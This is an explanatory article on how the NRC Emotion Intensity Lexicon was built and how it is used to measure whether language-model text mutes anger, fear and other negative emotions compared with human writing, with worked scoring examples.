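# Emotional tone of machine-generated text: measuring muted negative emotion with the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon

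## Emotion in text and how language models are trained

Emotional tone means the emotions that a text's wording conveys, whatever its author feels. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) traces the automatic measurement of emotional tone to work on customer reviews around 2000. Researchers now use the same methods to compare text from language models with human writing, and they often find that the models' text contains less anger, fear and disgust. One tool for such comparisons is the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon (the intensity lexicon for short), a list of English words from the National Research Council Canada, scored from 0 to 1 for how strongly each word conveys an emotion.

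Two invented accounts of the same dismissal illustrate the kind of difference at issue. One has blunt human wording:

> They sacked me by email on a Friday afternoon, after nine years. I'm furious. I'm scared about the rent, and the cheery note from HR made me sick.

The other has the wording of a typical AI assistant:

> After nine years with the company, I recently learned by email that my role was ending. It has been a challenging transition, but I am grateful for everything I learned and hopeful about what comes next.

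The facts are nearly the same in both versions. In the assistant's version, the bland "challenging transition" replaces "furious", "scared" and "sick", which expressed anger, fear and disgust. The assistant's version also adds gratitude and hope, which the human version lacked. So at least two things changed, and a count of angry words would miss the second.

### Three claims about muted emotion

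"Models mute negative emotion" can mean a positive shift, in which the average tone becomes more pleasant; a neutral shift, in which the wording expresses less pleasant and less unpleasant emotion; or a narrowed range, in which emotion varies less, whatever the average. The invented scores below illustrate the differences between these meanings, which people often confuse. Each text has a score for pleasant emotion, then one for unpleasant emotion, both between 0 and 1.

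| Invented set | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D | Mean pleasant | Mean unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Positive shift only | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Neutral shift only | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Narrowed range only | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

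In the positive-shift set, every text gains 0.1 of pleasant emotion and loses 0.1 of unpleasant emotion. The total stays at 0.6 per text, and the texts vary as much as the human ones do. In the neutral-shift set, every text loses 0.1 of each. Pleasant and unpleasant emotion remain balanced and the spread is unchanged, but the total drops to 0.4. In the narrowed set, both means match the human means, but the extremes are missing. Pleasant scores run from 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 in the human texts.

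In the last column, mean unpleasant emotion is 0.2 under both the positive and neutral shifts, so reporting only "less anger and fear" does not distinguish a cheerful writer from a flat one. Averages alone also don't show whether the range has narrowed. Detecting that requires a measure of spread, and a study needs to specify whether the spread is within a text or between texts. The range is narrow within a text when a story keeps one mild tone throughout, and narrow between texts when replies to a hundred different prompts all sound alike. Either can occur without the other.

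In real data, a shift toward neutral, a shift toward positive and a narrower spread of emotion often occur together. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a large enough neutral shift will also narrow the spread. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports a positive shift in simulated conversations and argues that they lose emotional diversity. But the three do not always occur together. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies and found agreement that generated text is more neutral, but conflicting results on whether it is more positive or more negative. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models editing human essays added both positive and negative words, which fits none of the three patterns.

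### Categories and dimensions of emotion

Most instruments use finer categories than "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The intensity lexicon has separate scores for eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. The list comes from the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who held that these eight are basic and that other emotions are combinations of them, such as optimism, which he described as joy plus anticipation. (His 1980 book had "acceptance" where later lists have trust, according to The New York Sun's *Robert Plutchik, Definer of Animal Emotions*.) He arranged the eight on a wheel in opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise. The pairs do not sort emotions into good and bad, since anger and fear are both unpleasant.

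The main rival list is shorter, with six emotions. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, discusses anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. The case for them rests largely on facial expressions that people recognise across cultures. Because of that evidence, Ekman had dropped an earlier belief that a single pleasant–unpleasant scale could capture the differences among emotions. Ekman calls the support robust for five of the six and less firm for surprise, which people in one of two preliterate cultures did not distinguish from fear.

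Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, used Plutchik's eight emotions to build the NRC Emotion Lexicon (the association lexicon), which is older and larger than the Intensity Lexicon and marks only whether a word is associated with an emotion. Their reasons were mostly practical. Annotating words for hundreds of emotions would have cost too much, the eight include all of Ekman's six, and Ekman's list is mostly negative. They did not claim that the eight are more fundamental than other sets. The choice matters for comparisons with models because joy is the only clearly pleasant emotion on Ekman's list, so a positive shift that took the form of more trusting language would not be measured.

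Psychologists still disagree about whether basic emotions exist. A word list can probably be useful without an answer, as long as English speakers broadly agree on which words convey anger and how strongly.

The alternative to categories is to place every emotion on a few continuous scales. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes the three that recur in studies of word meaning. Valence runs from displeasure to pleasure, so "banquet" is higher than "funeral". Arousal runs from passive to active, so "nervous" is higher than "lazy". Dominance, which concerns power and control, matters less here. Valence and arousal vary independently. Mohammad's instructions to raters describe a flower as positive and inactive, a party as positive and active, a murderer as negative and active, and "negligent" as negative and inactive.

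Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, asked 36 students to sort 28 words for feelings into eight categories, such as distress, excitement and sleepiness, and then to arrange the categories in a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten of the students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted, and most of the rest came close. When Russell plotted the 28 words from these sortings, "angry" and "afraid" fell in the unpleasant, high-arousal part of the circle, and "sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" in the unpleasant, low-arousal part.

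"Negative emotion" covers both agitated emotions, such as anger and fear, and calmer ones, such as sadness. If a model's text loses anger and fear but keeps its sadness, valence alone describes the change poorly, because the text has lost more agitation than unpleasantness. An average over all the negative emotions would show a modest fall and hide the difference between them.

Arousal is also easy to confuse with intensity, which in the intensity lexicon means how much of a particular emotion a word conveys. "Depressed", for example, conveys a great deal of sadness but describes a state with very little energy.

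### Instruments for measuring emotional tone

Three kinds of instrument turn text into numbers, and they take in different amounts of it.

To score a text with a word list, a program looks up each word, collects the scores of those it finds, and ignores the rest. The intensity lexicon has close to 10,000 entries, with scores based on people's choices of the most and least emotional word in small sets (Mohammad, 2020, *The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon (NRC-EIL)*). Unlike a yes-or-no list, it can give "condemn" a higher anger score than "irritate".

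An emotion classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It assigns labels or probabilities to a whole sentence or text, so context can affect the result. Mohammad's 2020 survey of sentiment analysis gives the example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off". Most readers will hear frustration in this sentence, but none of its words is overtly negative, so a word list would pick up little of it. A classifier trained on enough similar sentences may detect the frustration.

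To use a language model as a judge, a researcher puts any text and question in the prompt, and the model returns a rating or a choice. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate phrases for valence and arousal. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) used a model to compare pairs of responses for positivity. This method is the most flexible of the three, but it has a problem when language models also wrote the texts under study, because the judge and the writer may share some of their training and so might treat the same tone as neutral.

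Results from different instruments are hard to compare, even when each works well, because their labels differ. The classifier in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction written by models, has 28 labels, including "neutral". The study's main analysis groups anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as "conflict", and leaves fear and sadness in a remainder that it does not analyse. A fall in "conflict" in that study and a fall in "negative emotion" on the intensity lexicon are therefore related findings about different sets of emotions.

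None of these instruments measures what an author feels. A sentence reporting that a war has created a refugee crisis describes something terrible, whether it comes from a grieving relative or a newsreader. This makes it harder to study people's moods, but it is somewhat convenient for studying text from language models, because researchers can compare texts without deciding whether a model feels anything.

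### How a language model is trained

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model over very large collections of text until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It is likely to continue a furious complaint about an airline in the same angry tone, and a condolence letter in a gentle one. A base model's emotional tone therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and otherwise on the mixture of texts it was trained on.

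(Many emotion classifiers come from a similar recipe. Developers pretrain a model on raw text, such as Wikipedia and a large set of books, and then train it a little further on perhaps a few thousand sentences with emotion labels.)

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts and good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate the answers. The model learns the tone of the answers as well as their content.

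In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. In the classic version, developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Either method can give the language model a milder tone without anyone asking for it, if the people comparing answers lean slightly towards the calmer one over many thousands of pairs.

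Some models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The check does not depend on anyone's taste in prose, but this training can still change the model's prose because the same parameters produce both solutions and stories.

A released assistant has usually been through several of these stages, and researchers cannot separate the effects of each stage by comparing only the finished assistant with human writers. They also need the versions of the model from between the stages.

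### Where the difference could come from

One possible explanation is the pretraining text, which might contain less anger than the human writing used for comparison, or more encyclopedia articles and fewer arguments. A general positive lean in human language is sometimes offered as an explanation too. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, cites a 2015 paper by Dodds and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "universal positivity bias". But if all human writing leans positive, the comparison texts do too, and a model that reproduced the lean accurately would match them. For pretraining to explain the gap, either the model must exaggerate the lean or the pretraining text must differ from the comparison texts. In both cases, the gap should already be visible in a base model.

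Most people attribute the muted negative emotion in machine-generated text to post-training. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025), for example, links the positivity of assistants to tuning that penalises harsh or emotionally negative outputs. If that is right, a base model and its tuned version should differ in emotional tone when they write from the same prompts, and the difference should first appear at an identifiable stage of training.

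The remaining possible explanation for the difference in scores is the word list used to measure emotion. Readers might not notice a difference that appears in the scores. Model text and human text differ in vocabulary, formality and sentence structure, so a word list that covers one style better than the other will produce a difference in emotion scores that is partly due to its coverage. Scoring the same texts with a different kind of measure would help check this, though agreement between two measures is weaker evidence when both were built from similar word ratings.

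These explanations could all be true. A base model could lean slightly away from negative emotion, preference training could increase that lean, and a word list could overstate the result. The relative size of these effects could differ between anger and sadness.

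## How the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon was built

Part of the gap between human and model text may come from which words are in the lexicon and where their scores came from. Saif Mohammad, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada, built the lexicon and describes the procedure in *Word Affect Intensities* (2017). The paper gives results for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Mohammad added anticipation, disgust, surprise and trust later.

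### Choosing the words

Mohammad used two sources to draw up a separate list of candidate words for each emotion. Most English words convey little or no anger, for example, so asking people to judge all of them for anger would waste most of their effort.

One source was the association lexicon, which has 14,182 words, according to Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*. Mohammad and Turney had asked crowd workers to choose among four levels of association (none, weak, moderate and strong), but the published scores show only whether a word is associated with an emotion. "Soldier" and "aggression", two examples from *Two is better than one*, a comparison of emotion lexicons, therefore count equally as anger words. The words marked for an emotion in the association lexicon became candidates for that emotion's list in the new lexicon.

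The other source was Twitter. Mohammad had earlier collected tweets with hashtags such as #angry, #fear and #happiness, and treated each hashtag as a rough label for the tweet's emotion. For every word that occurred more than ten times in the collection, he computed its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,e)=\log\frac{\mathrm{freq}(w,e)}{\mathrm{freq}(w)\times \mathrm{freq}(e)}$$

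Here freq(*w*, *e*) is how often the word *w* occurs in tweets with the label *e*, freq(*w*) is how often the word occurs in all the tweets, and freq(*e*) is how often the label occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20,000 tweets, that 2,000 of them have an anger hashtag, and that "grrrr" occurs in 100. If the word had nothing to do with anger, about 10 of those 100 tweets would have an anger hashtag. If 40 of them do, the word occurs with anger four times as often as expected by chance, and its PMI is log 4, or 2 in base 2. A word like "bus", with 10 anger tweets in 100, would have a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. Mohammad kept the words with a PMI above 1.

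The frequencies in the formula must be proportions of the whole collection (for "grrrr", 0.002 divided by the product of 0.005 and 0.1). With raw counts, the ratio could never exceed 1, so no word would pass. Mohammad also describes a PMI above 1 as the sign of a greater-than-chance link, but any PMI above 0 indicates one. A cut-off of 1 requires more than twice the chance rate with base-2 logarithms, or more than about 2.7 times with natural ones, and Mohammad doesn't specify the base.

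The words taken from tweets included ordinary English words along with "soannoyed", "stfu", "thx" and deliberate misspellings such as "sux". Some didn't convey the target emotion, because words with opposite meanings tend to occur near each other. A fully automatic method would wrongly treat that closeness as a sign of shared emotion, which is one reason Mohammad wanted people to judge the words. Some odd candidates remain in the finished lexicon with low scores, such as "tribulation" in the joy list.

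### Best-worst scaling

Asking people to rate each word on a scale, say from 0 to 10, can produce inconsistent scores. One person may give a word 7.9 and another 6.2 while feeling much the same about it, and some people favour one region of the scale. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that people may also change what they take a given part of the scale to mean after seeing more examples. A finer scale doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, by giving people more distinctions than they can apply consistently.

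Comparing words is easier, because people can judge that "brutality" is angrier than "ultimatum" without giving either word a score. But a list of 1,500 words contains more than 1.1 million pairs, too many to compare individually.

Best-worst scaling keeps the comparisons and needs far fewer of them. Annotators see four words at a time and pick the one that conveys the most of an emotion and the one that conveys the least. The example in Mohammad's questionnaire for anger has the words "tree", "grrr", "boiling" and "vexed", with "boiling" as the most angry and "tree" as the least. Four words form six pairs, and these two choices put five of them in order:

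- "boiling" is above "vexed", "grrr" and "tree"
- "vexed" and "grrr" are both above "tree"

Only the order of "vexed" and "grrr" remains open, and the other sets in which those words appear provide evidence on that.

For a list of *N* words, Mohammad randomly generated 2*N* different sets of four. Each word had to appear in eight sets, and no two sets could share more than two words. Four people answered each set, so each word was part of 32 judgements. For 1,500 words, that means 3,000 sets and 12,000 answers, about 1% of the number needed to compare every pair of words once.

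Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, collected scores for how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, once with a rating scale and once with best-worst scaling, using the same total number of annotations. Best-worst scaling gave significantly more repeatable scores, and its advantage was clearest with about five annotations per term or fewer. The intensity lexicon used eight per term (four answers to each of 2*N* sets), so the method probably helped it less than it would help a project with fewer annotations per term.

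### What the annotators judged

Between 50 and 75 native English speakers living in the United States worked on each emotion. The instructions they received affect what the scores mean.

Annotators had to choose the answer they thought most native speakers would choose, so the scores estimate shared opinion rather than private reactions. A word counted if people associate it with anger, even if it doesn't express anger, so "argument" and "corruption" qualified as well as "furious". If one of a word's several meanings was strongly emotional, annotators were to judge that one, so they scored "mad" in the sense of angry, not mentally ill. For the association lexicon, by contrast, a separate question about each word's meaning directed annotators to a particular sense (Mohammad and Turney, 2011, *NRC Emotion Lexicon*).

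The questionnaire also included a rule of thumb that words with more anger tend to occur in many angry sentences. This is slightly different from intensity, since a mild word can appear often in angry sentences and a very angry word can be rare. The scores probably mix the two. "Brutality" has an anger score of 0.959, almost the same as "outraged" at 0.964, although it names a cause of anger rather than the feeling.

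### From choices to scores

A word's raw score is the share of judgements in which annotators picked it as the most emotional, minus the share in which they picked it as the least:

$$s(w)=\frac{\#\mathrm{most}(w)-\#\mathrm{least}(w)}{\#\mathrm{judgements}(w)}$$

This runs from −1 to 1. Mohammad regarded the amount of an emotion as something that starts at nothing and goes up, so he rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1:

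$$\mathrm{intensity}(w)=\frac{s(w)+1}{2}$$

Suppose annotators judged a word 32 times, picking it as "most" 20 times and "least" twice. Its raw score is (20 − 2)/32 = 0.5625, and its intensity is (0.5625 + 1)/2, or 0.781. A word never picked, or picked equally often as "most" and "least", would get 0.5.

Mohammad's paper prints a sample of real entries, including these:

| Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
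|---|---|---|---|
| outraged 0.964 | horror 0.923 | sohappy 0.868 | sad 0.844 |
| hate 0.828 | hellish 0.828 | cheered 0.773 | guilt 0.750 |
| cheat 0.630 | pandemic 0.664 | affection 0.647 | infertility 0.641 |
| suspicious 0.484 | stressed 0.531 | money 0.531 | isolated 0.547 |
| ultimatum 0.439 | disgusting 0.484 | healing 0.328 | hindering 0.359 |

With 32 judgements per word, scores can differ only in steps of 1/64, or about 0.016. Many printed values fit this. "Hate", at 0.828, is 53/64, which corresponds to 21 more "most" picks than "least" picks. Others, such as "outraged", fall between the steps, presumably because some words had slightly more or fewer than 32 usable judgements. A difference of 0.01 between two words is therefore smaller than the effect of one annotator changing one answer.

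"Healing" has a joy score of 0.328, which corresponds to eleven more "least" picks than "most" picks. Few people would call it a joyless word, but annotators judged it against words like "sohappy" and "superb". "Tribulation" has the same joy score, so a low score alone doesn't distinguish a mildly joyful word from one that reached the list by accident.

(The scores also date from a particular time. Annotators gave "pandemic" its 0.664 for fear by 2017, before Covid-19.)

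### Why 0.8 for anger does not equal 0.8 for joy

Each answer marks one word as "most" and one as "least", so the two totals are equal across a whole list. The raw scores therefore average zero and the rescaled scores average 0.5, or very close to that if some words had a few extra judgements. This is true of every emotion's list, however strong or mild its words are. If Mohammad had collected 1,500 words for slight irritation and nothing stronger, their average would still have been 0.5, and the word expressing the most irritation would probably have scored above 0.9.

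A score therefore ranks a word only against the other words on the same list. A score of 0.8 for anger and a score of 0.8 for joy both belong to words well above the average of their own lists, but they can't be read as equal amounts of feeling, because no annotator compared how much anger "hate" conveys with how much joy "cheered" conveys. A score near 0 means that annotators almost always picked the word as the least emotional of four candidates, though they may still have found some emotion in it.

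On this view, comparing human and model text on anger alone is reasonable because the same ranking applies to both. A claim that models lose twice as much anger as joy is harder to justify if it rests on the size of the scores, and so is any total that adds several emotions.

Mohammad (2026), in *Mapping the Emotional and Social Dimensions of Language*, a set of lecture slides, acknowledges this limitation of comparative methods: their scores "are all relative", whereas a rating scale anchors them. Words of Warmth, a newer lexicon described in the slides, averages people's ratings on a scale from −3 for maximum coldness to 3 for maximum warmth, where 0 has a fixed meaning ("appendix" scores 0.00). Its repeatability is also very high, at about 0.95. With enough careful ratings, a rating scale seems able to be both anchored and repeatable, so the intensity lexicon's scores are relative because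 of the method Mohammad chose, and a word list can avoid this.

### Quality control and repeatability

Mohammad ran the task on CrowdFlower, a platform for paid online work, and answered about 5% of the questions himself beforehand. He mixed these "gold" questions in with the others, and annotators who got one wrong were told immediately. Anyone whose accuracy on the gold questions fell below 70% could not continue, and Mohammad discarded all their answers. The check removes people who click at random, but it also trains the rest towards one researcher's judgement. Mohammad partly intended this, since he describes the gold questions as examples to guide annotators. It seems harmless for questions as easy as "tree" against "boiling", but less so when the choice is close.

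Mohammad assessed the scores by split-half reliability rather than by how often annotators agreed, the usual measure of quality in such work. Agreement doesn't suit best-worst scaling because annotators should split between two words that are about equally angry, and that split gives the words similar scores. To measure split-half reliability, he randomly divided the answers in half, computed a full set of scores from each half, and correlated the two sets. He repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

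| Correlation between the halves | Joy | Fear | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (Spearman) | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.904 |
| Linear (Pearson) | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.909 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the halves matched perfectly. Each half contains only half the answers, so scores based on all of them should be somewhat more repeatable than these figures. A second group of American annotators would probably produce nearly the same ranking.

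The paper's figures cover only the four original emotions, and the lists Mohammad added later may be less repeatable. In Mohammad and Turney's earlier work on the association lexicon, all five annotators chose the same level of association with disgust for 41.5% of terms, but did so with anticipation for only 20.7%.

Repeatable scores can still be wrong. The joy list gives "complement" a score of 0.647, the same as "affection". Perhaps annotators read it as "compliment". If most of them did, both halves of the data would contain the same mistake and agree closely. Both halves also use the same sets of four words. Each word was compared with at most 24 others, so a word that happened to be grouped with mostly mild ones would score too high in both halves. Split-half reliability cannot detect either problem. It also does not show that the scores measure the emotional tone of whole texts, which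 is a separate question of validity.

The published version of *Word Affect Intensities* (Mohammad, 2018) compares the entries with ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for 20,000 English words, which gives a partial check on what the scores mean. Words for anger, fear and sadness had very similar averages on all three scales, except that sadness words were slightly lower in dominance. Mohammad's survey of sentiment analysis adds that valence clearly separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, but that anger, fear and disgust words do not form distinct groups on the three scales.

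The separation by valence is reassuring. The result for sadness is more surprising, because Russell's students had grouped "sad" and "gloomy" with low-energy feelings. The difference probably arises because Russell used words for feelings, while the sadness list also contains words such as "suffering", "drown" and "deportation", which don't suggest calm. Some words also appear on several lists. A drop in the lexicon's sadness score could therefore mean that a text has lost either quiet, low-energy wording or words for violent events.

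### Versions and number of entries

The first release, version 0.5, was called the NRC Affect Intensity Lexicon and covered four emotions. Each entry pairs a word with an emotion, and a word can have several entries, so the lexicon's reported size depends on whether entries or words are counted. The *lexicon_nrc_eil* help page for textdata, a software package that downloads the lexicon, lists 5,814 entries. *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019) counts 4,192 different words. On average, each word had scores for about 1.4 of the four emotions.

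Version 1 followed in March 2020, with all eight emotions and close to 10,000 entries. Mohammad (2020), in *The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon*, explains that the new name better conveys the link with the NRC Emotion Lexicon. The 2017 paper described about 12,000 entries, or about 1,500 for each of eight emotions, but the released version has fewer entries, spread much less evenly across the emotions. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Navigating performativity via stage directions expressing emotion*, used version 1 to study translations of an Oscar Wilde play and published the number of entries for each emotion. The table compares their figures with the counts for the association lexicon in *Two is better than one*.

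| Emotion | Association lexicon | Intensity lexicon, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1,245 | 1,483 |
| Anticipation | 837 | 864 |
| Disgust | 1,056 | 1,094 |
| Fear | 1,474 | 1,765 |
| Joy | 667 | 1,268 |
| Sadness | 1,187 | 1,298 |
| Surprise | 532 | 585 |
| Trust | 1,230 | 1,564 |
| Total | 8,228 | 9,921 |

Version 1 has 5,814 entries for anger, fear, joy and sadness, the same as the total in version 0.5. So Mohammad seems to have kept the four original lists unchanged and added 4,107 entries for the new emotions. If so, the reliability figures for the original four still apply.

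The joy list grew the most, to nearly twice its size in the association lexicon, while the disgust list gained only 38 entries. Much of the extra joy vocabulary probably came from Twitter, since the sample entries include "merrychristmas", "bestfeeling" and "woot". Such words will rarely appear in an essay or an assistant's reply, so the joy list is effectively shorter for formal prose. Fear has three times as many entries as surprise, so it has more chances to match a word when scores are added up over a text.

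Mohammad also distributes the lexicon in more than 100 other languages, using Google Translate, which he last ran on the English words in August 2022. He considers the results markedly better than an earlier set from 2018, but warns that some translations may still be wrong or may just spell out the English word in another script. He justifies reusing the scores by arguing that most emotional associations are stable across languages. Even when the translation is correct, a Hindi or Polish word has the score that American annotators gave to the English word.

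## Scoring a text and grouping emotions into positive and negative

To compare human and model writing, a researcher has to turn word scores into text scores. A short program can do this, but its design choices can determine which of two texts scores as more negative.

### From words to a text score

The program works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into words.
2. It normalises the words, usually by converting capitals to lower case and removing punctuation, so that "Outraged!" matches the entry "outraged".
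3. It looks up each word in the list for each emotion, records every score it finds, and ignores words that are on no list.
4. It combines the scores for each emotion into one number for the text.

Many programs also reduce words to their dictionary form before the lookup. In English this can lose matches, because the lexicon has entries for inflected forms. Mohammad's printed sample includes "horrified", "cheered", "tragedies" and "difficulties", and a program that changes "horrified" to "horrify" may find nothing. A program can avoid this problem by looking up the word as written and trying the dictionary form only if that fails.

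Reducing words to their base forms is hard to do without in Finnish, where a noun can take more than a dozen case endings. Öhman and Rossi (2025), in *Combining Qualitative and Computational Approaches for Literary Analysis of Finnish Novels*, did this for 975 books before scoring them with a corrected Finnish translation of the intensity lexicon. They also edited the lexicon, for example removing "saada" (to receive) because Finnish uses it much like an auxiliary verb and its frequent matches had little to do with emotion. Such editing is sensible, but in a comparison of human and model text it should be done before anyone sees the results, since deleting one common word can shift every total.

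Three ways of combining the scores are common. For a text of *n* words, counting repeats, let *I*ₑ(*w*) be the score of word *w* for emotion *e*, *L*ₑ the list for that emotion, and *m*ₑ the number of words in the text on that list.

Sum of intensities per word of text:

$$D_e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,w_i\in L_e} I_e(w_i)$$

Mean intensity over matched words only:

$$M_e=\frac{1}{m_e}\sum_{i:\,w_i\in L_e} I_e(w_i)$$

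Share of words matched:

$$C_e=\frac{m_e}{n}$$

The share captures how often a text uses anger words, for example, and the mean captures how strong those words are. The sum per word combines the two, since *D*ₑ = *C*ₑ × *M*ₑ. A fall in the sum can therefore come from rarer anger words, milder ones, or both. (The share of words found on any of the eight lists, with each word counted once, is the lexicon's coverage of the text.)

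Texts can use emotion words equally often but differ in how intense those words are. *SELF & FEIL* (Öhman, 2022), which introduced the Finnish lexicons, reports a project on Finnish party manifestos from 1945 to 2019. Populist parties used about as many emotion words as other parties, but their words were significantly more intense. Measuring only the share of words that matched the lexicon would have missed this difference.

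The mean over matched words needs the most care. It is undefined for a text with no anger words, and dropping such texts removes the calmest ones from the comparison. If models do write less angrily, more of the dropped texts will be machine-generated. The mean also tends to vary little between texts, because the scores on each list follow a bell curve, with most words near the middle.

### Two passages scored by hand

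The two invented passages below describe the same dispute in 25 words each. The first is blunt:

> The agency kept our money for two months and then sent a bill. I was outraged, and my flatmate, who had lent it, was sad.

The second is milder:

> There were difficulties with the agency, and we felt stressed and isolated, but after a small gesture from them our health is back to normal.

Eight of the words are in Mohammad's printed sample, which shows each word on only one list. For "money", *Transition to Adulthood for Young People with Intellectual or Developmental Disabilities* (2022) also gives the scores for anticipation and trust. The totals here only illustrate the arithmetic, because the full lexicon would probably match a few more words and may have further entries for "outraged" and "sad".

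| Passage | Word | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | outraged | anger 0.964 |
| Blunt | sad | sadness 0.844 |
| Blunt | money | anticipation 0.586, joy 0.531, trust 0.359 |
| Mild | isolated | sadness 0.547 |
| Mild | stressed | fear 0.531 |
| Mild | difficulties | sadness 0.421 |
| Mild | health | joy 0.493 |
| Mild | gesture | joy 0.387 |

If anger, fear, disgust and sadness together count as negative emotion, the three measures give these results:

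| Negative emotion | Blunt passage | Mild passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of intensities | 1.808 | 1.499 |
| Sum per word of text | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| Mean over matched words | 0.904 | 0.500 |
| Share of words matched | 8% | 12% |

The blunt passage has two strong negative words and the mild passage has three weak ones, so the blunt passage is more negative by the sum and the mean, but the mild passage is more negative by the share.

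The sum per word and the mean over matched words can also give opposite results. Suppose the blunt passage described the flatmate as "away", which is on no list, instead of "sad". Its sum per word falls to 0.039, below that of the mild passage. But its mean over matched words rises from 0.904 to 0.964, because "outraged" is the only negative word left. The mean would also rise if a model removed mild negative words and kept the strong ones, and a study using it could report that the model had intensified negative emotion.

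For the positive side, suppose that joy and trust count as positive and that anticipation counts as neither. The program adds up each side and subtracts:

| | Blunt passage | Mild passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positive total | 0.531 + 0.359 = 0.890 | 0.493 + 0.387 = 0.880 |
| Negative total | 0.964 + 0.844 = 1.808 | 0.547 + 0.531 + 0.421 = 1.499 |
| Difference | −0.918 | −0.619 |

Dividing by 25 gives differences of −0.037 and −0.025 per word. The mild passage is less negative overall, as most readers would expect.

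Counting anticipation as positive too raises the blunt passage's positive total to 1.476 and its difference to −0.332. The mild passage has no score for anticipation, so its difference stays at −0.619, and the blunt passage becomes the less negative of the two. This reversal comes entirely from the word "money", which here refers to money the writer had lost.

Öhman and Rossi argue that word lists work best on texts of moderate length, because one word can dominate the score of a very short text, while the mix of emotions in a very long and varied text drifts towards the mix in the lexicon itself. An AI assistant's replies are often only a few hundred words long, so a comparison usually needs to average over many of them.

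### Which emotions count as positive

The association lexicon labels words as positive or negative, as well as by the eight emotions. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), a study of language models' effect on writing, could therefore use the lexicon's own lists, which include "boon" and "civil" as positive words and "aberrant" and "begging" as negative ones. Öhman points out that the intensity lexicon has no such labels. To report a "positive" or "negative" total from it, researchers must choose which emotions to add together.

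Five of the eight emotions are easy to group, because joy is pleasant and anger, fear, disgust and sadness are unpleasant. Trust is usually positive as well. Mohammad and Turney compared their annotations with the General Inquirer, an older dictionary that marks words as positive or negative. Its negative words were mostly associated with anger, fear, disgust and sadness, and its positive words with anticipation, joy and trust.

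That result gives some support for counting anticipation as positive, but people anticipate bad things too. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* lists "announcement" and "approaching" among its examples of anticipation words, and both could refer to good or bad events. Öhman and Rossi note that anticipation usually counts as a positive emotion, but that it "can be either positive or negative" because words related to fear also tend to be on the anticipation list.

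Surprise is just as ambiguous. Mohammad's survey of sentiment analysis describes joy as always positive, but surprise as sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A researcher could still defend counting surprise as positive, because Mohammad and Turney found that people also linked joy with most of the surprise words in one older emotion lexicon. But the words in that lexicon came from a list of emotion terms, and surprise words in ordinary prose may be linked with joy less often.

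The decision matters for whole books as well. Öhman and Rossi published intensity sums per 10,000 words for four Finnish works of fiction. *Arkielämää*, which early critics called optimistic, covers one summer day in a village. In *Rautatie*, an old couple make their first railway journey. *Kauppa-Lopo* is a tragic story of a poor outcast, and *Hurskas kurjuus* opens with the execution of its hero during the Finnish Civil War. The table subtracts the total for anger, disgust, fear and sadness from three different positive totals. (The Finnish lexicon has no surprise list.)

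| Work | Joy only | Joy and trust | Joy, trust and anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arkielämää* | −46.1 | 175.3 | 332.0 |
| *Rautatie* | −39.1 | 94.7 | 230.1 |
| *Kauppa-Lopo* | −88.6 | 70.2 | 212.8 |
| *Hurskas kurjuus* | −180.2 | 8.9 | 215.7 |

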